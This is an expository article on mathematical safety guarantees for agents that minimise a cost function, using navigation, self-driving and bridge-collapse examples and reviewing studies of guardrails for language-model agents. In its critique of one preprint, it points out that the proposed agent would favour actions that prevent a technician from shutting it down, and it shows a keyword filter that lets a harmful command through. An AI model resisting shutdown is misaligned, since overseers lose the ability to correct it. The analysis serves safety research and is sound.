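# Conditional safety guarantees for agents that minimise a cost function

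## Agents that minimise a cost, and what a safety proof about them states

A conditional safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that an artificial agent will never do anything unsafe if certain premises hold. In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a chess program or even a thermostat. Many of these proofs concern agents that predict what each available action would lead to, use a cost function to turn each prediction into a number, and take the action with the smallest number. If the function gives every unsafe action a higher number than some safe one, the agent never picks an unsafe action. This is easy to prove, but it is much harder to establish that the function does this for every action people would call unsafe.

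The design is old and very common. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the standard model of artificial intelligence, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) points out that other disciplines work the same way. Control theorists, who design feedback systems such as autopilots, minimise cost functions. Statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise utility. One of his examples is route-finding in GPS navigation, which is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

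### A navigation program as an agent

Suppose a driver asks a navigation program for a route to the station. The program uses a map with travel times for each road to predict how long each route would take. The map and the predictions are its world model, which describes what each action would lead to. Its cost function is the number of minutes a route takes.

The motorway takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 70 minutes on the tenth, when it jams. The main road always takes 45. The program has no information about which kind of day it is, so it compares expected costs, the averages of the possible costs weighted by their probabilities. For the motorway this is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 43 minutes, so the program chooses the motorway. One drive in ten will then take 25 minutes longer than it would have on the main road, and the driver may miss a train. The calculation does not include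 missed trains, so if missing one matters more than a few minutes on an average day, somebody has to write that into the cost function.

Much more ambitious designs have the same structure. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) summarises LeCun's proposal for an autonomous AI made of connected modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor module proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores the predictions. The agent then takes the action that minimises expected future cost. It can estimate an action's cost without trying the action first. Dawid and LeCun compare the cycle to model-predictive control, an established engineering method in which a controller plans ahead using a model of the machine it steers. The main difference is that LeCun's agent learns its model.

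The cost module has two parts. Designers hard-wire the first, the intrinsic cost, which represents basic needs such as avoiding pain. The second, the critic, is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. So even in an agent that learns most of what it knows, people set part of the objective by hand and training supplies an estimate of the rest, and either part could be wrong.

### Decisions that follow one another

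The navigation program chooses once. Most agents of interest choose again and again, and each choice changes the situation in which they make the next. The usual formal model for this is the Markov decision process. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is one of the choices open to the agent in that state. A policy is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. In one line of notation, the process is

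(S, A, p, c, γ), where the next state s′ has probability p(s′ | s, a).

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The function p gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The cost of that action in that state is c(s, a), and γ is a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, so earlier history matters only if the present state records it.

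The designers' choice of what to include in a state matters because a cost function of this form can depend only on what the state and action describe. If the state lists roads and traffic but leaves out the depth of water at a river crossing, no cost function over those states can assign a higher cost to crossing deeper water.

To compare policies, the agent adds up costs over time:

J(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

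Here π is the policy, E means the expected value, and the subscripts count time steps. The tutorial by Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, takes γ to be at least 0 and less than 1, so each cost counts for less than the one before. This discounting keeps an infinite sum of costs finite as long as the individual costs are bounded.

Discounting also affects how much weight the agent gives to distant harm. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1,000 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds less than 0.03 to the total, so the agent will accept it to avoid a cost of 1 now. With γ = 0.99, the same harm adds about 366. A designer who picks γ for computational reasons also decides how much late disasters count, perhaps without noticing.

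### Cost and reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn policies from trial and a numerical signal, usually speaks of maximising a reward. Define the reward as r(s, a) = −c(s, a). Every term in the sum above then changes sign, and so does the total:

V(π) = −J(π).

The policy with the smallest expected cost J is therefore the policy with the largest expected reward V. In the driver's case, the motorway scores −43 and the main road −45, so the program picks the motorway whether it minimises cost or maximises reward.

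Reinforcement learning and optimal control use different words for the same concepts. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists equivalent terms: an agent is a controller, an action is a control, and the reward of a stage is the opposite of its cost. The course notes *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) call the reward and cost conventions "trivially equivalent".

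Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers tend to set different objectives. A control engineer often starts from a target state with zero cost and assigns a positive cost to any departure from it. Vernade and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. A reinforcement learning researcher typically asks it to run as fast as possible, while a control theorist would typically ask its joints to follow a set path. These objectives may well differ in how safe they are, but either can be written as a cost or as a reward, and the choice of sign doesn't affect safety. A theorem about agents that maximise reward therefore also applies to agents that minimise cost, as does any known way for reward-maximising agents to go wrong.

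### Objectives and unsafe sets

A third route, a lane that crosses a river at a ford, takes 31 minutes. It has rained all night, and the water is deep enough to carry off a car.

The intended objective is what the designers, or the people affected, want the agent to achieve and avoid. In this example, the driver wants to reach the station soon and unharmed. The stated objective is the one the designers wrote down or trained, including any constraints. Suppose it is to minimise travel time without using any road on the highway authority's list of closures. The unsafe set contains the actions or outcomes that are in fact unacceptable, which this morning include driving through the ford. The stated unsafe set contains those that the formal description marks as unacceptable, which here means using any road on the list. At six o'clock the highway authority has not yet closed the ford. The program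 compares routes of 31, 43 and 45 minutes, checks the list, and sends the driver into the river, having correctly minimised travel time and obeyed the constraint.

The two sets can also differ the other way round. A road may stay on the list for a day after the repair crew has gone home, and the driver then loses a few minutes needlessly. Only the first kind of mismatch invalidates a safety proof. The second kind makes the program less useful, and a program whose list contained every road would be perfectly safe but of no use.

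Timing makes the unsafe set harder to define, because harm can become unavoidable before it occurs. A car doing 80 kilometres an hour ten metres short of the water is still dry, but the driver can no longer keep it dry. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, defines an agent's safe set as the largest region of states from which safety can still be maintained. By that definition, the car left the safe set further back up the lane. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore needs an unsafe set that also includes the states from which harm can no longer be avoided.

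The designers, the driver and the people who live along the lane may also disagree about what is unacceptable, so it matters whose intentions count. The difficulty of stating an objective whose pursuit gives people what they intend is called the specification problem, and it is why the gap between the two sets is hard to close by taking more care.

### Valid proofs with false conclusions

A proof is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. For example, if a program never uses a road on a list, and every impassable road is on that list, then the program never uses an impassable road. This reasoning is valid, but if an impassable road is missing from the list one morning, the second premise is false and the program may send a car into a river.

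Engineers have long known this problem, and the Quebec Bridge is a well-documented case. The Phoenix Bridge Company was building a cantilever bridge over the St Lawrence River, with Theodore Cooper as consulting engineer for the bridge's owners. According to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, the planned main span grew from 488 metres to 549 metres, but the company kept the self-weight it had calculated for the shorter span, 276 meganewtons. The real bridge would have weighed 325 meganewtons, or 18 per cent more. Stresses calculated correctly from the lower figure would still be too low, so checking the arithmetic would not have helped.

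When Cooper found out, he estimated the increase in stress at about 7 per cent, judged the design adequate and let the work go on. On 29 August 1907 the unfinished bridge fell into the river and killed 75 men (Griggs 2016, *Quebec Bridge, part 2*).

The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) attributed the collapse mainly to the defective design of the lower chords, large compression members near the main pier. But the commissioners thought that the error in the weight had hastened the disaster, and that it would have condemned the bridge even if the chords had been strong enough. They also criticised the specifications, which everyone involved had accepted without protest, for allowing higher stresses than any past practice had established. The permitted stress was a different sort of false premise, because it defined what counted as unsafe, like the list of closed roads,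 while the weight was part of the description of the world, like the program's map. A calculation that compares the two can go wrong through an error in either, and the error will not show in the calculation itself.

Proofs about agents that minimise a cost have the same form. Vernade and colleagues work through a classic example from control theory. The next state is a fixed linear function of the present state and action, and the cost is a weighted sum of squared departures from a target and squared effort, with weights that the designer chooses. Under the best policy, the cost still to come falls at each step by exactly the cost just incurred, so it never rises, which proves that the system is stable around its target. The proof applies to the real machine only if the linear equations describe it, and it does not establish whether the target is a good place for the machine to be.

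Recent work on AI safety sometimes states the premise about people openly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies an agent that combines an optimising policy with mentor policies, which take over in some situations. It proves that, with one parameter set high enough, the optimising policy will never be the first to take an action that fits any given simple description. If that description is "this completes a catastrophic sequence of actions", and people can trust the mentors never to complete such a sequence, then the whole agent never will. The mathematics doesn't establish that the mentors are trustworthy or that "catastrophic" has a simple formal description, so the guarantee has to assume both.

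One can occasionally calculate how much a doubtful premise weakens a guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems that come with a proof of safety relative to an explicit world model and an explicit safety specification. In their simple example, a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If n is a thousand, this is about 37 per cent when ε is one in a thousand, and about 99 per cent when ε is one in a hundred thousand. These are lower bounds, since a wrong prediction need not end in harm. But the formula only covers errors in the world model. If the specification leaves out some kind of harm, the system can satisfy it with probability 1 and still cause that harm.

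Dalrymple and colleagues have a fair reply to anyone who takes this as an argument against proofs. Every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so people can examine them. This helps only if somebody does examine them and acts on the result. The assumed weight of the Quebec Bridge was an explicit number, and the consulting engineer knew it was too low, but the Royal Commission found that his approval had given nearly everyone else a false feeling of security.

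Their definition of a guaranteed safe system also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. No verifier can produce those criteria, so for any proof of this kind we should ask which premises are needed to conclude "the agent does nothing unsafe" from "the agent minimises this cost", and who has to supply them.

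## The basic theorem and its five premises

The theorem behind these guarantees takes only a few lines to state and prove. An agent has a finite set of actions, and c(a) is the cost of action a. Some of the actions are unsafe. Let mₛ be the cost of the cheapest safe action and mᵤ the cost of the cheapest unsafe one. The agent takes an action with the smallest cost, and if several tie it may take any of them. Then

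every cheapest action is safe if and only if mₛ < mᵤ.

The inequality is the separation condition, and the difference mᵤ − mₛ is the margin.

For the proof, suppose first that the inequality holds. Every unsafe action costs at least mᵤ, which is more than mₛ, so some safe action undercuts it and it cannot be a cheapest action. Now suppose the inequality fails, so that mᵤ ≤ mₛ. Then the unsafe action that costs mᵤ costs no more than any other action, safe or unsafe. It is a cheapest action, and the agent may take it. (If no action is unsafe, mᵤ counts as infinite and the condition holds. If no action is safe, mₛ counts as infinite and it fails.)

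The same theorem covers agents that make many choices in a row, if each "action" stands for a whole policy and its cost is the policy's expected total cost, J(π). This makes the condition harder to check, because it now compares the lowest-cost safe policy with the lowest-cost unsafe one. With only ten states and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ policies that fix one action per state, which is over a million.

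The condition is equivalent to the conclusion, so anyone who asserts the condition has already asserted that the agent is safe. The theorem is still useful because it turns a question about behaviour into a comparison of two numbers. But comparing them requires knowing which actions are unsafe and what cost the function assigns to each, and the proof doesn't help with either.

### A route that strikes a cyclist

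To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a self-driving car minimises its travel time in minutes plus a penalty of 1,000 for striking a pedestrian. Its designers forgot to include a penalty for striking a cyclist. The car can take three routes, and it correctly predicts what would happen on each.

| Route | What happens | Stated cost | Cost with cyclists added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 minutes, nobody hurt | 12 | 12 |
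| B | 8 minutes, strikes a pedestrian | 1,008 | 1,008 |
| C | 7 minutes, strikes a cyclist | 7 | 1,007 |

The car takes route C. Suppose the designers had proved that it would not strike a pedestrian here. Their proof still holds, because the lowest-cost route that spares pedestrians has a cost of 7 and the lowest-cost route that strikes one has a cost of 1,008. But they applied the theorem to a stated unsafe set containing only B, while the actual unsafe set contains B and C. For the actual set, the lowest-cost safe action has a cost of 12 and the lowest-cost unsafe action has a cost of 7, so the separation condition fails.

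Raising the penalty for pedestrians to a million would not protect the cyclist, because C's cost would still be 7. If the designers add a penalty of 1,000 for striking a cyclist, C's cost rises to 1,007 and the car takes A, with a margin of 1,007 − 12 = 995.

### How much error the margin absorbs

Real agents work with estimates, and they often stop searching before they have found the very best action. Write ĉ(a) for the agent's estimate of the cost of a, and suppose that every estimate is within e of the true value. Suppose also that the agent settles on an action whose estimated cost is within h of the lowest estimate. Then it stays safe if

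mᵤ − mₛ > 2e + h.

To see why, let s be the cheapest safe action and u any unsafe one. The agent may underestimate the cost of u by up to e, and overestimate the cost of s by up to e:

ĉ(u) ≥ mᵤ − e and ĉ(s) ≤ mₛ + e.

Subtracting gives ĉ(u) − ĉ(s) ≥ (mᵤ − mₛ) − 2e, which is greater than h by assumption. The lowest estimate is at most ĉ(s), so ĉ(u) is also more than h above the lowest estimate, and the agent will not choose u. The bound is the best possible, because with a margin of exactly 2e + h the estimate for u can be too low by e and the estimate for s too high by e, and the agent may then take an unsafe action.

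With cyclists in its cost function, the car has a margin of 995. It needs a margin of more than 25 if its costs are wrong by at most 10 and it optimises to within 5 of the minimum.

An omitted hazard can make the margin negative, so the margin can't absorb it as it would a small error. In the original example, the car calculated the stated cost of route C perfectly, and both e and h were zero, but the margin was 7 − 12 = −5. Better estimation or search can't help when the margin is negative.

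We could instead treat the corrected cost function as the true one and the original as an estimate of it. The estimate for C is then wrong by 1,000, so the bound requires a margin above 2,000, but the margin is only 995. A bigger penalty doesn't close this gap, because the error grows with the importance of whatever the designers forgot. If the penalty for striking anyone is P, the margin is P − 5, but leaving out cyclists causes an error of P, so the bound requires a margin above 2P.

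### What has to be true of the machine

To get from the theorem to the claim that a particular machine does nothing unsafe, we need five premises:

1. The cost function separates safe actions from unsafe ones.
2. A safe action exists.
3. The agent's predictions are accurate enough.
4. The optimisation succeeds, or comes close enough.
5. The system that people built really pursues the stated cost.

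Separation and the existence of a safe action determine the margin. Bad predictions increase e, and bad optimisation increases h. The last premise is that the machine chooses by cost. The theorem assumes this, so it has to be established outside the mathematics.

Separation requires only that the cost function give some safe action a lower cost than every unsafe one, so the function doesn't have to capture everything people want. If it tripled every travel time in the example, it would be wrong about all of them, and the car would still take route A as long as the function included cyclists. But separation has to hold in every situation the agent meets, including for unsafe actions that nobody thought of, and one unsafe action with a low enough cost would break it.

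In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that no explicit function will completely capture a developer's intent, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit. This seems right for general-purpose systems, but for a machine with few actions in a closed workshop, it may be possible to list everything that could go wrong. Even when the cost function is wrong, separation can still hold, because the function can still give the safe actions low enough costs.

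The premise that a safe action exists is about the world, so changing the cost function cannot make it true. A car too close to a flooded ford to stop has only unsafe actions left, and an agent that minimises cost would take the one with the lowest cost. Designers often add a default action such as stopping, which is safe in a car park but not on a level crossing. For an agent that acts over time, the premise has to hold at every step.

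### Whether the predictions are accurate

The car in the example knew what each route would lead to, but an agent usually has only probabilities. Suppose the cost function assigns 1,000 to striking a cyclist, and the car estimates a probability q of striking one on route C. The expected cost of C is then 7 + 1,000q, so the car prefers A, which has a cost of 12, only if q is above 0.005. If the real probability is one in 50 but the car's world model estimates one in 1,000, the car calculates an expected cost of 8 for C and takes it, even though the cost function is correct.

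A natural way to check a world model is to compare its predictions with a sample of recorded events. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives an example, a chess variant on a five-by-five board, in which a model passes this check perfectly but lacks a rule that decides about half of all competently played games. The missing rule is that if both generals survive 100 turns, the player with more pieces wins. Players who move at random seldom get that far with unequal pieces, so the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games.

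The experiment matched a planning program that searched ahead with the true rules against one that used a hand-written model without the extra rule. The program with the incomplete model scored 40.4 per cent over 2,400 games, counting draws as half a win, while a program with the true rules scored 49.5 per cent against an identical opponent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. Yet an incomplete model of this kind was right about at least 98 per cent of the positions that its own planner visited.

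Aguilar Martín also had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, write the game's code 20 times from a rulebook that left out the rule. Nine of the programs matched every sampled transition. For all nine, the sample happened to contain no game that the missing rule decided. These programs scored only 34.5 per cent. When the rulebook was complete, all 20 programs matched every sampled transition and scored 47.1 per cent.

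If a rule decides a fraction r of random games, a sample of N games contains no example of it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For this rule and 40 games, that probability is about 36 per cent. Bringing it below 1 per cent takes 180 games, and doing the same for a hazard that turns up once in 100,000 runs would take about 460,000 runs. More examples did not solve the problem, because in every variant that Aguilar Martín tried, the language models encoded the rules they had been given and failed to infer the missing one.

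Testing a model on positions that a competent planner reaches works better than testing it on random play. In a second game, built around hidden information, a faulty model was correct on all 8,156 checks from random play, but an agent using it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. This method helps only people who already have a planner they can trust.

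Aguilar Martín designed both games to have this weakness. None of six candidate rules from two existing games was both rare in random play and decisive in competent play. On small games with complete rules, the sampling check found the faulty models. So the results show that the failure can happen, but give little evidence of how often it does. Still, many serious accidents also depend on something that almost never happens in ordinary operation.

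A machine-checked proof does not remove the difficulty. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game by playing it, writes them in the proof language Lean, and proves what the rules allow. They gave it two unwinnable levels, with budgets of 18 and 35 units when winning took at least 19 and 36. In all six runs, the system proved that no sequence of moves could win within the budget, and Lean accepted the proof.

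These proofs also gave a lower bound on the cost of winning, and two of the six bounds were wrong. One put the minimum at 20 units when it was 19, and the other at 47 when it was 36. Both proofs were valid, but the learned rules left out moves the real game allowed. In one case the agent had not learned that its block collects fuel by growing onto it. In the other it had attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain had blocked it.

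Suppose winning represented causing harm, and people had relied on the second bound to give the agent a budget of 40. They would have concluded from the proof that the agent could not cause harm, when it could have done so at a cost of 36. A model used to prove that something cannot happen must include every way it could happen.

When Pan and colleagues told the system only that a lower-cost win existed, it found the two faulty rules and proved correct bounds. They knew such a win existed because they had exhaustively searched the game's program. They also used the program to show that five of the six impossibility proofs carried over from the learned rules to the real game. For agents outside computer games, a program that contains the true rules is rarely available.

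Some designers add a predictive guardrail to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools or controlling a body. Before the agent executes a proposed action, a second model, or a second call to the same one, predicts what the action would lead to. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction but were free to ignore it, and agents with a gate that blocked actions on the basis of the prediction and asked for a revision. The study tested four models on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. The table gives the scores without predictions and with the gate.

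| Model | Office: adherence to safety rules (0–100) | Office: task completion (0–100) | Household: confirmed safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The gate improved adherence for all four models on office tasks. On household tasks, it improved adherence for one model and lowered it slightly or clearly for the other three. It used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on office tasks and about three times as many on household tasks. Optional predictions had less effect. On office tasks, adherence fell by 3.4 points for Qwen and 1.9 for GLM, and rose by 0.6 for Gemini and 2.6 for Terra.

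Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions separately, using seven prediction models on recorded tasks. Some models classified most actions correctly but missed many of the risky ones. This can easily happen when risky actions are rare. If five actions in a hundred are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95 per cent accurate. Several models also missed more risks when predicting beyond the next action. The theorem requires the error e to be small for the unsafe actions in particular, which average accuracy doesn't establish.

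### Whether the optimisation succeeds

For an agent that searches explicitly through its options, h measures how far the search falls short of the optimum. The navigation program can compare all its routes, so its h is 0. A chess program cannot examine every line of play, so its h is greater than zero and usually unknown.

Most current systems get their behaviour from training, so the optimisation happens before anyone uses them. Maier and colleagues call the belief that training produces a model which really minimises its stated objective the objective satisfaction assumption. In their formal version, the trained model has to be as good as the best of all possible functions, measured over the situations it will meet after deployment. They split the shortfall into three parts:

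shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error arises because a network of a given size can represent only some functions. Estimation error arises because the network learns from a finite sample, which differs from the situations it will later encounter. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it reaches the best parameters. Maier and colleagues take all three errors to be at least zero, conclude that the assumption holds only if each is zero, and argue that in practice none is.

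This isn't quite right, because the optimisation error can be negative. The setting that fits the training sample best may do worse on new situations than one from earlier in training, which is one reason engineers stop training early. A negative optimisation error could offset some of the estimation error. But the total can't be negative, and it could be exactly zero only by a remarkable coincidence, so the conclusion still holds.

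Whether a shortfall matters for safety depends on the margin. The objective satisfaction assumption requires perfect minimisation, but the bound 2e + h allows some shortfall, so an agent can fail the assumption and still be safe. A more serious problem is that the shortfall is averaged over situations, while the theorem requires h to be small in each one. Suppose a network chooses route A on 999 drives and route C on the thousandth. With cyclists in the cost function, choosing route C costs 995 too much, but this raises the average cost per drive by less than one minute, so the network would look excellent on a chart of average cost.

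### Whether the system pursues the stated cost

The trained system need not contain the cost function used to train it. Training selects a network that scores well on that function, but many different networks would score equally well on the same examples. If every cyclist in the training examples kept to roads with a painted cycle lane, a network that avoided hitting cyclists and one that avoided painted lanes would earn identical scores. The second network would drive competently in a new town but hit cyclists on roads without painted lanes, even though the designers had included cyclists correctly in the cost function.

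Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the stated one only in training. Maier and colleagues cite *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) for the claims that such failures are common and that some inputs will continue to produce them as models and datasets grow. Their own paper reports no experiments, but argues that a finite sample always leaves the learning problem underdetermined, so far more functions fit the sample than would behave well everywhere.

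An image classifier illustrates the general mechanism. It learned to associate foliage with insects and may fail on an insect against an unusual background. The classifier had no real goal, so the error did not make it pursue anything, but a similar confusion in an agent can lead it to pursue the wrong goal competently.

Deployment can also change the situations a system faces. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its users do, a feedback effect known as performativity. Similarly, a navigation program that sends every driver down the same quiet lane will soon underestimate how long the lane takes. So a system can match its training objective well at release but less well a year later because of its own effects.

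More recent evidence comes from the second half of Zhao and colleagues' study, which examines whether an agent acts on the predictions it gets, a simpler matter than learned goals. In the office tasks, the four models asked for an optional prediction in 25 to 47 per cent of cases. They changed their proposed action after 88 to 95 per cent of these requests, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0 to 20 per cent.

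The researchers also tampered with the predictions that Qwen received through the gate. When they replaced the explanations with unrelated text, adherence to the safety rules rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5 points. They take this as evidence that the agent was not using the content of the predictions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gate still received the predictor's verdict of risky or not risky, and that verdict may account for most of the gate's effect.

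Reversing the verdicts as well gave the highest adherence mentioned for Qwen, 90.1, but task completion was 13.7. Judged by a safety score alone, this would be an improvement. Presumably the gate was now blocking the harmless actions, which are the majority, so the agent did too little to break many rules.

In another test, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result. Adherence was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions. Correct information about the next step did not stop the agent from breaking rules later. The theorem assumes an agent that predicts the consequences of each option, scores them and chooses the option with the lowest score. It may not apply to a language model with a predictor attached, because the model may not choose actions this way.

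A correct specification is therefore necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient. It is necessary because the separation condition is equivalent to the conclusion. An agent with a faulty cost function may still behave safely by luck, for example if its search happens to miss the low-cost unsafe action. Even with a perfect cost function, a car can strike a cyclist if it has no safe route left, fails to predict the cyclist, searches badly, or learned to avoid paint.

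### A guarantee "by construction"

The easiest way to get the separation condition is to stipulate it. Berdinsky and Ushakov (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, an unreviewed preprint, propose an agent with a closed loop between two subsystems. One holds a fixed list of weights for the agent's goals, the D-vector, and the other represents the state of the world. A number S measures the health of the loop:

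S = log(max(ρ, 1)) × C.

Here ρ is the loop's gain, the factor by which a signal can grow as it travels around the loop, and C is the number of independent cycles in the loop. The agent scores each action by ΔS, the change it would cause in S, and rejects actions that would lower S. According to the preprint, any action that harms a human has a negative ΔS "by construction of the D-vector", so the agent never selects one.

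Berdinsky and Ushakov present this as a safety guarantee with proofs checked in Lean, but neither of the two theorems they print involves actions, people or harm. They print a proof of the first, which is that S is positive if ρ is greater than 1 and C is at least 1. This is true because the logarithm of a number above 1 is positive, and so is its product with a positive whole number. They print only the statement of the second, which is that a certain kind of loop has positive integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness.

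Their Lemma 2 is the result that does concern choice, and under it actions that preserve the loop dominate actions that weaken it. They attribute the Lean proof of this lemma to a companion preprint. Even if that proof is flawless, the lemma as stated is about damage to the agent's own loop. Extending it to the safety of people requires the further premise that whatever harms a person also damages the loop. This premise is the separation condition, which the preprint stipulates. One of the preprint's predictions limits harm to harm "as specified by the *D*-vector", which is the stated unsafe set.

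The premise is also open to doubt. A technician who switches the agent off breaks the loop. By Lemma 2, actions that prevent the shutdown dominate actions that allow it, and the formula for S does not include the effects of those actions on the technician.

The construction is also missing. The D-vector does not appear in the formula for S. One of the printed programs defines a D-vector, with a weight of a billion on the protection of life, but never uses it in a calculation. Keeping goals out of the text the agent reads might well make them harder for an attacker to overwrite, but it would protect a bad list of goals as well as a good one.

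In the printed demonstration of a power manager for a phone, the programmer encodes the harmful action of cutting the mobile connection by setting two of the loop's weights to zero. S then falls from 1.253 to 0, and the program blocks the action. The harmless alternative, dimming the screen, slightly lowers one weight, so S falls to 1.224. Because this change is also negative, the program's own rule blocks dimming too, leaving the agent with no permitted action.

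A second demonstration takes commands in words. It blocks any command that contains both a word from one list, which includes "hospital" and "connection", and a word from a second list, which includes "battery" and "save_energy". The paper's example of an attack contains words from both lists, so the program blocks it. The program would also block "emergency switch hospital to battery", but it would execute "kill hospital connection", which contains no word from the second list.

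## Writing safety into the problem: penalties, constraints and filters

Designers usually try to make the separation condition true by adding a large penalty for failure to the cost function, like the 1,000 minutes for striking a pedestrian. They mostly choose the size of the penalty by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when a penalty is large enough to guarantee safety, and whether it harms the agent's performance on the task.

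One way to define safety is as staying out of a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. Since failure can become unavoidable before it occurs, this approach uses the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. *From Refusal to Recovery* calls this the safe set, and it is also known as the viability kernel.

We can calculate the kernel for the car heading towards the flooded ford. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 metres per second each second, a car at speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop. A state with the water x metres ahead is in the kernel if x is at least v²/16. At 80 kilometres an hour this distance is 31 metres, so the car that is still dry ten metres from the water left the kernel 21 metres earlier.

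### When a finite penalty is enough

The result holds under five conditions:

- The system is deterministic, so the present state and action fix the next state.
- The task's rewards, and therefore its costs, are bounded, and the agent discounts them.
- The failure set is closed (it includes its own boundary) and absorbing (nothing that enters it gets out).
- An optimal policy exists.
- For some fixed T, the system fails within T steps of leaving the viability kernel, whatever the agent does.

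With some finite penalty, every optimal policy then stays safe when started from any state in the kernel, and does as well on the task as any safe policy can. Larger penalties keep both properties, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

The proof looks at the moment when the agent is about to leave the kernel. Let G be the most it could save on the task by leaving. G is finite because the task costs are bounded and discounted. Failure follows within T steps, so a penalty of p adds at least γᵀp to the cost. Leaving is therefore always a loss if

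p > G / γᵀ.

This simplifies the threshold given by Massiani and colleagues, which uses explicit bounds on the rewards inside and outside the kernel instead of G. If the penalty is above the threshold, the agent never leaves the kernel, and the penalty does not affect which safe policy it prefers. If the failure set is not absorbing, a finite penalty is still enough, but it has to be higher because the agent can collect rewards after failing.

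The condition on T is harder to meet than it looks, because smooth equations of motion in continuous time usually violate it. Under such equations, a system that starts just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail, as can a pencil balanced almost exactly on its point. Massiani and colleagues concede this, but reply that real systems don't take unlimited time to fail, so the smooth equations are the less accurate description on this point. That seems fair for a falling robot, but it is less clear for slow harms, where nobody may know an upper limit on the delay.

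### Failures a long way off

The factor γᵀ in the threshold can make the necessary penalty very large. With γ = 0.9, a failure 50 steps away keeps 0.9⁵⁰ of its weight, or about 0.5 per cent. A penalty of 1,000 then counts for only 5.15, so it does not deter the agent from a shortcut that saves 6 now and ends in failure. The penalty would have to be 6 / 0.9⁵⁰, about 1,165, or about 226,000 if the failure came after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps, a penalty of 10 would be enough.

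Massiani and colleagues show the same effect with a robot on a shelf. They deliberately use a perverse reward function, under which the robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off. For their choice of shelf length, robot speed and discounting, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time, 39 if it lasts 3, and 295 if it lasts 5.

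They conclude that if one bad state leads inevitably to another, designers should penalise the earlier one. In the shelf example, the penalty should be for crossing the edge, not for hitting the floor. For the car, it should be for passing the last point at which it can stop. This is good advice, but it requires designers to know where the viability kernel ends, and for complicated systems they rarely do.

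The necessary penalty also depends on how designers specify the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching its target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the right height at any speed, the necessary penalty was 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved still collected the reward as it passed through. When they instead gave it negative rewards for high speed and thruster use, the necessary penalty was 136. In the last two cases, the size of the rewards was of the order of 1 per step. Adjusting the task reward to speed up learning may therefore make a previously sufficient penalty too small.

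The theorem also assumes that the agent finds an exactly optimal policy, which is demanding under discounting. Suppose a policy behaves perfectly for 200 steps and then leaves the kernel. Its cost is higher than that of the best safe policy, but with γ = 0.9 discounting shrinks the difference to less than a billionth of what it would be if the agent left at once. The earlier bound therefore can't rule out this policy unless the search shortfall h is tiny. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis breaks down when a neural network approximates the values, and leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety then.

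### Failures that happen by chance

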